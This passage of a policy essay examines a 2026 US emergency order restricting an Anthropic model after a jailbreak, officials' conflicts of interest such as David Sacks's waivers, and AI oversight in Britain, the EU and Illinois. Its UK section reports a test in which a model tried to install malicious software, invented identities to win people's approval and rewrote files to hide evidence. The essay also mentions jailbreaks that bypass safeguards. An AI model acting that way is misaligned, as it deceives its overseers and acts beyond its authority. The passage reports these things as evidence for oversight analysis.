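"Cooperate" could mean withdrawing a dangerous model, but it could also mean accepting the Pentagon's contract terms. Michael said people could count on the president to act "should there ever be a real issue", which suggests the narrower meaning, concerning dangerous models. But he had negotiated the failed contract and then written the memo that declared Anthropic a security risk. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, he wrote that "the hammer of justice" had smashed the company's arguments. He may be able to judge the next model on its merits, but an official who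 has fought a company this publicly shouldn't decide whether it is cooperating.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The government had good reason for concern in June. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had found severe flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", including one that had gone unnoticed for nearly three decades. It withheld that model from the public because of the danger. If Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, anyone with an account might have been able to use similar capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face a month later involved a different company's models, but it showed that AI systems could carry out real attacks.

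Speed matters in such a case because attackers can start using a jailbreak as soon as they learn of it. Writing a rule with public comment takes months, and even a hearing with a week's notice would leave attackers a week to use the jailbreak. Secrecy can matter too. Publishing the details could teach attackers the technique, and a company might not report the next jailbreak if it expected the government to publish its report. If intelligence agencies knew that a Chinese group had gained access, revealing this could expose how they found out.

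Some of the officials' actions are also hard to explain as a vendetta. They asked OpenAI to make changes too, and they let trusted users back onto Mythos after two weeks and lifted the controls a few days later. The order also hurt them politically, because the administration had promised not to hold back American AI. Trump's adviser David Sacks later blamed the rise of a strong Chinese model partly on America "tying itself in knots" over government approval. Even Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

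This is a strong argument for a power to act within hours, but a much weaker one for never explaining the decision. Anthropic had added safeguards by July 1, so publishing an account of the jailbreak then would have helped attackers less than on June 12. Some details might still have been dangerous, since a similar technique could work on other models, but officials could have left those out.

### Why the two kinds of order look alike

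A justified emergency order would probably come suddenly, name one company and give few details. An order meant to punish a critic would look much the same, because the official who wrote it would also cite national security and have even more reason to keep the evidence secret. Wilf-Townsend writes that the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's self-interested rebuttal.

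Waiting and watching doesn't help settle whether the June order was justified. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a critic of the administration thinks there is a 20 percent chance it was, and a supporter thinks there is an 80 percent chance. If four in five justified orders would be sudden and secret, and so would four in five political ones, then learning that this order was sudden and secret shouldn't change either person's estimate.

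Suppose the government publishes a test of the same jailbreak on several companies' models, and that the test would show Fable to be clearly more dangerous than its competitors in 70 percent of cases where the order was justified but only 20 percent of cases where it was political. The result wouldn't prove either the critic or the supporter right, but it should change their estimates. If Fable does come out worse, the critic should raise her estimate that the order was justified from 20 to 47 percent. If it doesn't, the supporter should lower his from 80 to 60 percent.

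Motives can also be mixed. An official may sincerely fear a model and also enjoy restricting a company she dislikes. Without lying to anyone, she might then read an ambiguous result more harshly than she would for a company she liked. Evidence of how she treated similar cases is therefore usually more useful than evidence of her feelings.

### What disclosure would tell them apart

A comparison with other models would be the most informative result to publish. Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could also do what alarmed the government about Fable. Testers could check this by giving both models the same code and counting the serious flaws each found and exploited. They could publish the counts without the prompts. If GPT-5.5 did as well as Fable, the government would have to explain why it had restricted only one company. It might have a good reason, such as Fable also being able to do something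 worse.

A dated record of the decision would also help. In the Pentagon case, some of the most damaging evidence was that Michael's memo came after two of the measures it supported. Lin could see this only because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce its files. For the Fable order, a similar record would show when the warning arrived, who assessed it, when officials asked Anthropic to act and what the company replied. It could settle whether Anthropic refused to withdraw the model, as Michael says. It should also list officials' contacts with other AI companies, since a competitor could gain a great deal from a restriction on Fable.

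Officials could also state in writing, when they issue an order, what would end it. If the order requires a company to stop a particular jailbreak, and officials lift the controls once testers confirm that it has, the order looks like a safety measure. If the conditions keep changing, or the controls end after the company makes an unrelated concession, it looks more like leverage. Anthropic did add safeguards before the June controls ended, which is some evidence that those controls were a safety measure. The evidence would be stronger if officials had published the condition in advance.

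None of this has to slow down the response to an emergency. Commerce could still send its letter on a Friday evening and publish the reasons a month later, with the dangerous details removed. A judge or a few members of Congress with security clearances could see the rest. They would be a weaker check than the public, because they depend on the same agencies for technical advice and can't say much about what they learn. But they could at least confirm that a written finding existed before the order was issued.

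Officials could also abuse their powers by letting a friend's dangerous model through, and records of restrictions alone would not reveal this. The favored company would have no reason to sue, and reporters would see no model taken offline. To detect such favoritism, the government would need to record every serious warning it receives about a frontier model, including those it doesn't act on. An inspector could then compare the jailbreak that led to Fable being taken offline with similar reports about other companies' models and ask why officials had treated them differently.

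## Financial and electoral ties between officials and AI companies

An inspector who found that officials had acted on a jailbreak of one company's model and ignored a jailbreak of another's would probably check next whether any of them owned shares in either company. An official has an interest in a decision if she would gain from a particular outcome, and an opportunity if she can also influence it. Proving favoritism takes further evidence that the interest changed her decision, such as a record of her treating similar companies differently. For example, a town councillor who owns a field beside a proposed road and votes on the route has both an interest and an opportunity, but she may have chosen that route because it was the cheapest.

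American ethics law is mostly designed to keep officials out of decisions in which they have a stake, so that prosecutors don't have to prove an official's motives.

### What the law forbids, and when officials can waive it

The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* makes it a crime for an executive branch official, including one at an independent agency, to knowingly take part in a government matter that affects her own finances. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) requires her to stay out of any matter with a "direct and predictable effect" on her financial interests or on interests that the law treats as hers, such as her spouse's. Those include the interests of a company with which she has arranged a future job, but not those of a company that she only hopes will hire her.

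An official with a financial stake in an AI company usually doesn't have to sell it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*, federal law contains no general duty to divest, though the statutes governing some regulatory agencies ban particular holdings and ethics officers can require a sale. Congress could include such a ban in a law on AI oversight. The ban would probably survive *Trump v. Slaughter*, since it wouldn't limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

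An official can also get an ethics waiver. Under the U.S. Code, she must first fully disclose the interest to whoever appointed her. That person can then let her take part by finding in writing that her stake is too small to be likely to compromise her work. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a guide by the law firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys, explains that for some temporary advisers, the appointing official can instead certify that the government's need for the adviser outweighs the potential conflict. In both cases, the person who wanted to hire the official or adviser also judges the conflict.

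Many of these advisers are special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. The advocacy group Public Citizen notes that this category lets the government use outside experts who keep their private jobs, and that most special government employees have sat on advisory boards. The ban on acting in one's own financial interest covers them, but the Justice Department's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006) says that other rules sometimes apply to them less strictly.

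The ban doesn't cover the president or vice president. The statute originally didn't mention them. In 1974, while Congress was considering Nelson Rockefeller for vice president, the acting attorney general advised that applying it to a president might be unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest*. Congress later wrote the exemption into the statute, and no court has ruled on the constitutional question. The exemption has a practical justification, because nobody else can make some of a president's decisions if he has to step aside, but it leaves the official with the most power over AI companies under the fewest restrictions.

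### What David Sacks sold and kept

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He agreed to serve if he could keep working at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he founded, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). The White House made him a special government employee and gave him one waiver for crypto and one for AI.

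Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*, reported that Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings. Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, reported that he had also begun selling his interests in about 90 venture capital funds. The table combines these accounts with the Times's count of what remained.

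| | Sold, or in the process of selling | Kept by Sacks or Craft |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto | Over $200 million, at least $85 million of it his own | 20 investments, including the custody firm BitGo |
| AI | Stakes in companies including Meta, Amazon and xAI | 11 companies by the White House's classification, 449 by the Times's |
| Venture funds | Interests in about 90 funds | Craft itself, where he remained a partner |

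The White House said Sacks had started or completed the sale of "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that could raise a conflict-of-interest concern. This can be true even if he and Craft kept 449 investments with ties to AI. The White House labeled only 11 of them as AI interests and classified the other 438 as software or hardware companies. Its figure also includes unfinished sales. The percentage probably refers to value, because 11 companies would be less than 1 percent of his holdings by number only if he had started with more than 1,100. For example, an investor who sells $99.5 million of Meta shares and keeps $500,000 in start-ups has sold over 99 percent of his holdings, but a favorable policy could multiply the value of the start-ups far more than Meta's.

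Neither count measures the conflict well. The White House left 41 companies with AI in their names out of its AI category, and it classified Palantir, which advertises AI-powered automation, as "software as a service". Gizmodo pointed out that almost every technology start-up has recently turned to AI, so the Times probably counted some companies whose fortunes hardly depend on AI policy. The value of each stake would be more useful than the number of stakes, but Sacks's public filings don't include it.

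Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, made a similar complaint about the crypto waiver. It relied on Sacks's remaining private crypto investments being less than 3.8 percent of his total investment assets. Clark told Loizos that this might be a trivial sum for a law professor but was "a heck of a lot of money" for Sacks. If his assets were worth $1 billion, it could be as much as $38 million. She also objected that the waiver ignored how much the investments might grow, although federal rules require officials to consider potential profit. Craft owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, a stake worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. In 2025 Sacks promoted a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies with a steady price, and BitGo advertised that its services fit the new rules. BitGo filed to go public two months after the law passed.

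In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Clark called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved them and that the job had cost him a lot of money. The White House said he had addressed potential conflicts, and his spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders defended him, according to Fortune (2025).

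The ethics office's approval offers limited reassurance because the final decision belonged to the White House. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted the crypto waiver as saying that the decision was ultimately "within the sound discretion of the agency", meaning the White House. *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, an article in The Lever, reports that Trump had fired the ethics office's director a month before. A new director appointed by the same president might have reached the same conclusion honestly, but she would have known that he had fired her predecessor.

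The sources also disagree about when the AI waiver took effect. The Times dates both waivers to March 2025. Loizos dates the AI waiver to June, and Axios (2025) reported that the White House posted a memo on his AI holdings on June 13. The date matters because in May Sacks negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. The White House said he had stayed out of matters that could affect his finances until he had sold the investments or received a waiver. If the waiver came in June, that can be true only if he had already sold everything the deal could affect, and his filings don't say when he sold. His spokeswoman said none of his holdings benefited from the deal. His lawyers also disputed that he had lacked an AI ethics letter for a time, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025).

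### Did the investments change his advice?

Sacks influenced policy. He worked to remove Biden-era limits on chip exports. In July 2025, he and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, met Trump in the Oval Office and argued that a ban on selling chips to China was helping Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. The Times reports that Trump cleared the sales before the meeting ended.

This is good evidence that their advice affected a decision, but not that Sacks's investments affected his advice. The Times reasons that spreading Nvidia's chips would expand the AI industry and so help his companies. That gives him a financial interest, though a much less direct one than owning Nvidia shares. He may also have believed what he said. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who lobbied against Sacks's policies, told NPR that Sacks's judgment worried him more than Sacks's conflicts did. If Bannon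 is right, Sacks would have given the same advice even if he had sold all his investments.

The interest could still have mattered earlier, when Trump chose an adviser. A president who appoints an investor will probably get an investor's opinions, and rules on recusal or divestment don't change that. Showing that the money itself made a difference would require finding decisions where Craft's interests conflicted with Sacks's stated principles and checking which he followed. Neither his critics nor his defenders have offered such a comparison.

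The other examples are weaker. Craft had a stake in Anduril, a weapons maker. Sacks helped draft an AI plan that called for more military AI, and two months after it came out, Anduril won a $159 million Army contract. Anduril said its relationship with the Army predated the plan. Vultron, which sells AI software to government contractors, advertised its connection to Sacks when it announced new funding, but its chief executive said it had secured the money before Sacks joined the government.

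Sacks planned for his podcast, *All-In*, to host the July 2025 event at which Trump presented the AI plan, and the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, prevented *All-In* from being the only host, according to two people who spoke to the Times. Sacks's spokeswoman said the reception never took place and the podcast lost money on the event. Wiles's intervention shows that informal checks can work, but it depended on one person deciding to object.

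### Counting to 130

In September 2025, eight Democratic and independent lawmakers asked Sacks how many days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the 130-day limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). By the date of their letter, 167 business days had passed, so he would have stayed within the limit by working fewer than about four in five of them. He had said he would spend half his time in Washington, or about 84 days. But the ethics office counts any day on which an unpaid adviser does more than trivial work, so answering government emails while in California could have put him over the limit. The White House said it counted the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser, but it didn't publish the number.

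David Sacks left his role as AI and crypto czar on March 26, 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that Sacks hadn't served his 130 days consecutively. Spread over 14 months, they would come to about two days a week, which seems little for someone who negotiated chip deals and shaped executive orders.

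Sacks kept some influence after leaving his role as a White House adviser. Reuters reported that he would co-chair the president's science and technology council, from which he could make recommendations on subjects beyond AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also sits on the council. Congress created the category of special government employee for advisory bodies like this one, whose members have less power than Sacks had in the White House. Sponsors of the *SEER Act 2025*, a bill on special government employees, said the real problem was the few who had as much authority as senior full-time officials.

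### The task force and the president's family

The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, have worked in government, law, and business. According to Mint, Jay Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later served as a federal prosecutor. Andrew Ferguson worked at law firms and in the Senate. Emil Michael was Uber's chief business officer until 2017, and Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that manages more than $45 billion.

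Kupor's former firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has the most obvious interest in AI policy. NPR reported that the firm, OpenAI and Google lobbied for months for the December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But past employment is weaker evidence of a conflict than a current investment, because Kupor may share his old colleagues' outlook and remain friends with them without profiting when their companies do well.

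All four men hold Senate-confirmed posts, so unlike Sacks, they have to file public financial disclosures. Nominees also sign agreements about their investments. In one agreement filed with the Office of Government Ethics, a former senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive promised to sell his Palantir shares within 90 days of confirmation and to stay out of matters affecting the company until he had sold them. Selling shares limits conflicts of interest much better than a waiver does, though an official who has sold his shares could still return to the company later.

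The president's adult children can invest as they like. Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, which has invested in Anduril and Elon Musk's xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser, had agreed shortly before the inauguration to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the Trump family's crypto company, World Liberty Financial. Tahnoon also leads the Emirates' AI efforts. Four months after the inauguration, the administration agreed to the chip deal that Sacks had negotiated. The White House and the company denied any connection.

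The family had a large interest in good relations with Tahnoon, and the president had the power to approve the chips. But the administration had other reasons to want the deal, including billions in sales for American companies and a chance to keep the Emirates from buying Chinese technology. The timing alone can't show which of these mattered. Ethics law doesn't cover the president, so he didn't need a waiver, which would have described his family's interest in advance.

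### Access without shares

Companies can also influence decisions in which the officials involved have no financial stake. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he doesn't directly oversee AI testing. People familiar with the administration said the private sector trusted Bessent. The government then imposed the export controls on Anthropic.

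Amazon's interests were mixed, because it develops competing models but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Its warning apparently affected a decision and may have been correct. Other companies have reason to worry, though, because a researcher at a small security firm who found the same jailbreak probably could not have called a cabinet secretary.

AI industry leaders also seem to have influenced the president directly. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported in May that they had persuaded him to retreat from an order on AI. Trump signed the order for voluntary model review on June 2. If Kahn is right, people with a great deal of money at stake changed a government decision, at least for a time. Persuading an elected official is legal, and citizens do it every day, but few can reach the president so easily.

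### Money in the 2026 midterms

The ethics rules cover an official's own finances, so they don't restrict campaign money. An AI company can't give a regulator shares, but the people who run it can give unlimited sums to a super PAC, a group that spends money on elections without coordinating with candidates.

Before he joined the government, Sacks gave $1 million to a super PAC that supported JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and in 2024 he hosted a $12 million fundraiser for Trump at his home. In May 2025, while advising the president, he was reportedly due to co-host a dinner for the crypto industry, at $1.5 million a person, to raise money for a super PAC aligned with Trump. Warren's letter about his waiver mentioned the dinner, but the waiver system doesn't cover fundraising.

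Donors from the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, according to its filings with the Federal Election Commission.

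Both AI networks supported Republicans as well as Democrats, so the Democratic victory in November doesn't show which network did better. The number of their candidates who won doesn't show this either, because a group can build an impressive record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. The spending may also influence legislation without changing any election result. A state legislator who sees a super PAC spend millions against a colleague who wrote an AI safety bill may decide not to write one herself.

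The donations are consistent with the suspicion that the executive branch treats AI companies according to their political giving, but other facts weaken the case. OpenAI's president gave to Trump's super PAC, and in June officials asked OpenAI to change a model. Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side of the AI debate, and officials barred it from defense work and then restricted its models by order. However, OpenAI's president gave his own money, not the company's. The Pentagon issued its ultimatum 12 days after Anthropic announced its gift, but their contract dispute had begun the previous autumn. When Judge Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic, she cited its public criticism as the reason, not its political spending.

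### The government as shareholder

The government can have a financial interest of its own. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel by converting roughly $8.9 billion in promised grants into shares. The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, also licenses chip exports and houses the AI testing center, so it now has a reason to want Intel to do well while it makes decisions that affect all chipmakers.

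In the same month, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. Trump told reporters he had asked for 20 percent in return for approving the sales. In December he agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, in China, with the government taking a 25 percent cut. Trump himself described the payment as a condition of the license, so readers don't have to infer that money affected the decision.

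The money goes to the public, so this isn't corruption in the ordinary sense, and a defender could compare the payment to a tax that discourages sales the government would rather limit. But export licenses are meant to keep dangerous technology from adversaries. If a chip would help China's military too much, paying the US Treasury doesn't make the sale safer, and if the chip is harmless, the government has no security reason to require a license. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of interest when it collected royalties from the oil companies it inspected.

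Government shares in AI developers would bring this conflict closer to model testing. In June 2026 Fortune reported that Sacks had called Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for government equity in AI companies a "stupidity tax", while Trump was considering public stakes. If the government owned 10 percent of a developer worth $500 billion, and delaying a dangerous model reduced the developer's value by 4 percent, the government's stake would lose $2 billion, or 200 times the testing center's yearly budget. Officials wouldn't lose their own money, but Treasury officials would notice the loss. If the government owned shares in only one developer, it would also gain whenever it delayed a competitor's model.

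A reasonable argument for public shares is that taxpayers would receive part of the profits from a technology that may put many of them out of work. A tax on all AI companies could raise money for the same purpose without giving the government a reason to favor particular companies.

### Officials who later join the industry

The prospect of a future job can also influence an official. Economists and accounting researchers have measured this in two American agencies, with different results.

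Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many later work for the law firms that file applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications. The study shows an effect on average, but doesn't prove that any particular examiner did a favor.

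Ed deHaan and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the lawyers who left for private law firms had achieved stronger results, such as larger penalties or more charges against chief executives, which suggests that they had not gone easy on defendants to please future employers. Law firms apparently wanted to hire lawyers who had proved they could win. However, the study did find some signs of leniency in smaller groups.

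Both studies followed people who chose to leave, so neither can fully separate the effect of expecting a future job from the traits of people who take such jobs. But the difference between their findings makes sense. Future employers can see how an SEC lawyer performs in court, while a patent examiner who approves a doubtful application attracts little attention, and the firm that benefits is most likely to remember it.

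A government AI tester who may later work for a developer has more reason to be tough if her findings are published. If the government publishes her finding that a new model can hack into a bank, every developer can see that she is good at her job, and one that wants to find its own flaws may hire her. If the finding stays secret, the developer she embarrassed may be the only company that knows about it. The testing center therefore took away one of its staff's best reasons to be tough when it stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026. The small number of developers makes this worse, since a tester who offends one of them may lose a fifth of her possible future employers.

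### Does expertise require a financial stake?

The government needs testers from the industry because few other people can do the work, so banning movement between government and industry would probably leave it with fewer good testers. The SEC study suggests that such movement can even strengthen oversight.

But this argument justifies hiring people with experience without justifying letting them keep their investments. A tester who sells her shares still knows just as much about jailbreaks. Venture capitalists have a better excuse than most for keeping theirs, because shares in private start-ups can be hard to sell quickly. Recusal wouldn't have solved the problem for Sacks either, since an AI adviser who stayed out of every matter affecting 449 companies with ties to AI would have had little left to do. The White House could have given him a narrower job, published the value of each remaining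 stake so that others could judge his advice, or chosen someone with fewer investments.

The White House's treatment of Collin Burns is the strongest reason to doubt that it was accepting conflicts of interest simply to get expertise. Burns gave up his Anthropic equity to lead the testing center and still lost the job within days, reportedly over his ties to the company. Sacks kept hundreds of investments with a waiver and stayed for 14 months. The two jobs were different, and officials may have had undisclosed reasons for removing Burns. But when the White House can waive one person's conflict and cite a smaller one against another, it can use ethics rules to favor its allies.

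## Oversight in Britain, the European Union and the US states

David Sacks's waiver and Collin Burns's removal came from the same White House. But American developers also sell their models in places where the White House does not appoint the officials who oversee AI. Britain tests frontier models within a ministry that also promotes AI, the European Union regulates them through the European Commission, which also negotiates its trade deals, and Illinois gives enforcement to an elected attorney general.

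| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses | The technology ministry | The European Commission | The governor chooses the head of the emergency agency; voters elect the attorney general |
| Who pays | The government | The EU budget | Large developers, through fees |
| Power to compel | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines | Can ask a court for penalties of up to $3 million |
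| What must become public | No legal duty | Developers' summaries of their training data | Redacted audits and a yearly state report |
| Other aims | Economic growth, good relations with Washington | Trade, less dependence on American technology | Rivalry with the president's party |

### Britain's testers

The AI Security Institute has almost no formal protection from officials' other political interests. It has no statute of its own, and it belongs to the technology secretary's department, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) notes. The same department wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so the technology secretary courts developers while also being in charge of the people who test their models. *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer told ministers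 in January 2025 to make AI adoption and growth a top priority.

Ministers can also change the institute's purpose without a vote, as they did in February 2025. The government had founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to study everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, put "Security" in its name, added a team on criminal misuse and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also presented a new agreement with Anthropic meant to help the economy grow. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Trump had returned to office less than a month earlier, and his administration disliked government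 work on AI bias, but the timing alone can't show that Kyle was trying to please it.

The institute's main advantage over the American testing center is its funding. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and says it got £240 million from the government in 2025. The money pays for testers who can find problems the developers have missed.

The institute has also published alarming results about a company that ministers were courting. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a later test in which Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically told it to do any of this, and the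 researchers stopped the test after about an hour. The institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

This is good evidence that a body inside a ministry that promotes AI can publish bad news. But it wasn't the hardest test of the institute's independence, because Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was dangerous. A harder test would be a result that contradicted a company's claims, for example by showing that its safeguards didn't work, because that would harm the company more. The British findings in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents are closer to that test. Outsiders still can't tell what the institute has found but not published.

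### Losing access

In September 2026 the institute faced pressure from a different government. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. According to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, Politico had two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official. The institute wrote in a letter that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. That fits the report but doesn't confirm it, since Anthropic may have had its own reasons for limiting access.

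On October 12 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he didn't name every model. Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to keep its access. He was confident about future access but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

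Protecting the institute's director from dismissal would not have helped, because nobody threatened her job. A legal power to demand models might have helped, if the developer cared enough about selling in Britain to obey. Narayan promised to legislate wherever necessary. But according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers in his plans.

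The negotiations also created a risk that the institute's staff will soften their conclusions without being asked. If the institute's access to models depends on ministers staying on good terms with Washington, it could lose access to the next one by publishing a report that embarrasses an American company or contradicts an American official.

### The European Commission

The EU AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €50 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

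The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, so a commissioner who wants lower American tariffs works alongside one who may want to fine an American company. The AI Office also has a dual mandate. In November 2026 it briefed an advisory body on both its enforcement and its "innovation work", according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Outsiders have some ways to hold the AI Office accountable. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that 60 independent experts support the office's enforcement work, and that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. If a developer's employee reports a violation, the office can't later claim that it didn't know, though it can still decide not to act.

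During the 2023 negotiations over the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final law left it inside the Commission. A separate agency could keep trade negotiators out of individual cases, but it would also be less accountable to voters. Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, which is a blunt way to correct a bad decision about one AI model, but it might not have even that power over an independent agency.

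### Did trade change a decision?

In July 2026 the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law from the AI Act. Trump openly pressured the EU in response, accusing it of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Researchers and campaign groups still urged the Commission to use its new AI powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who was among them, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

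The powers took effect on schedule, and within the month the AI Office used the mildest of them, formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

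There is no public evidence that trade changed any of these decisions. Trump's threat put pressure on the Commission, but it still went on to question leading American developers. A request for information carries little political risk, however. A large fine on an American company during tariff talks would be a much better test, and the Commission had not reached that point. In November three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and, if needed, removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

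If the Commission imposes no fine, it won't be easy to know why. The companies may have complied, the Commission may be working at its usual pace, or commissioners may be avoiding a fight with Washington. Delay can hide leniency, as it did at Japan's nuclear safety agency. A published timetable would help because officials would have to explain why they missed a date.

European officials might also be tempted to be too harsh. The Commission wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology, a policy known as tech sovereignty, and Help Net Security expected the new powers to add to tension with American developers (*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A fine on OpenAI would help European competitors even if nobody at the Commission intended that. The requests about training data are reassuring because anyone can check whether a company has published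 a summary. Outsiders can't check the safety requests this way unless they know who received them.

### What the omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, through a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The rules for systems such as software that screens job applicants now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

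These delays are poor evidence that Brussels gave in to Washington. They help European companies as well as American ones, and they came from legislation, not from an official deciding a case. The omnibus also kept August 2026 as the start date for the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, the powers that matter most to the big American developers. And it added a ban, from December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

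### Three states with similar laws

US governors and state attorneys general don't work for the president, so *Trump v. Slaughter* gives him no power to dismiss them. California adopted a frontier AI law in September 2025, New York passed its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives July 7, but the database Digital Policy Alert lists July 6, citing the governor's office.

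The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. From 2028, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. They must follow the plan and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have. From 2027, they must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

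The state's emergency management agency, which answers to the governor, receives the reports and charges developers for the cost of running the system. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the governor can't dismiss him because voters elect him separately. A governor who wanted to punish a developer would therefore need the attorney general's help.

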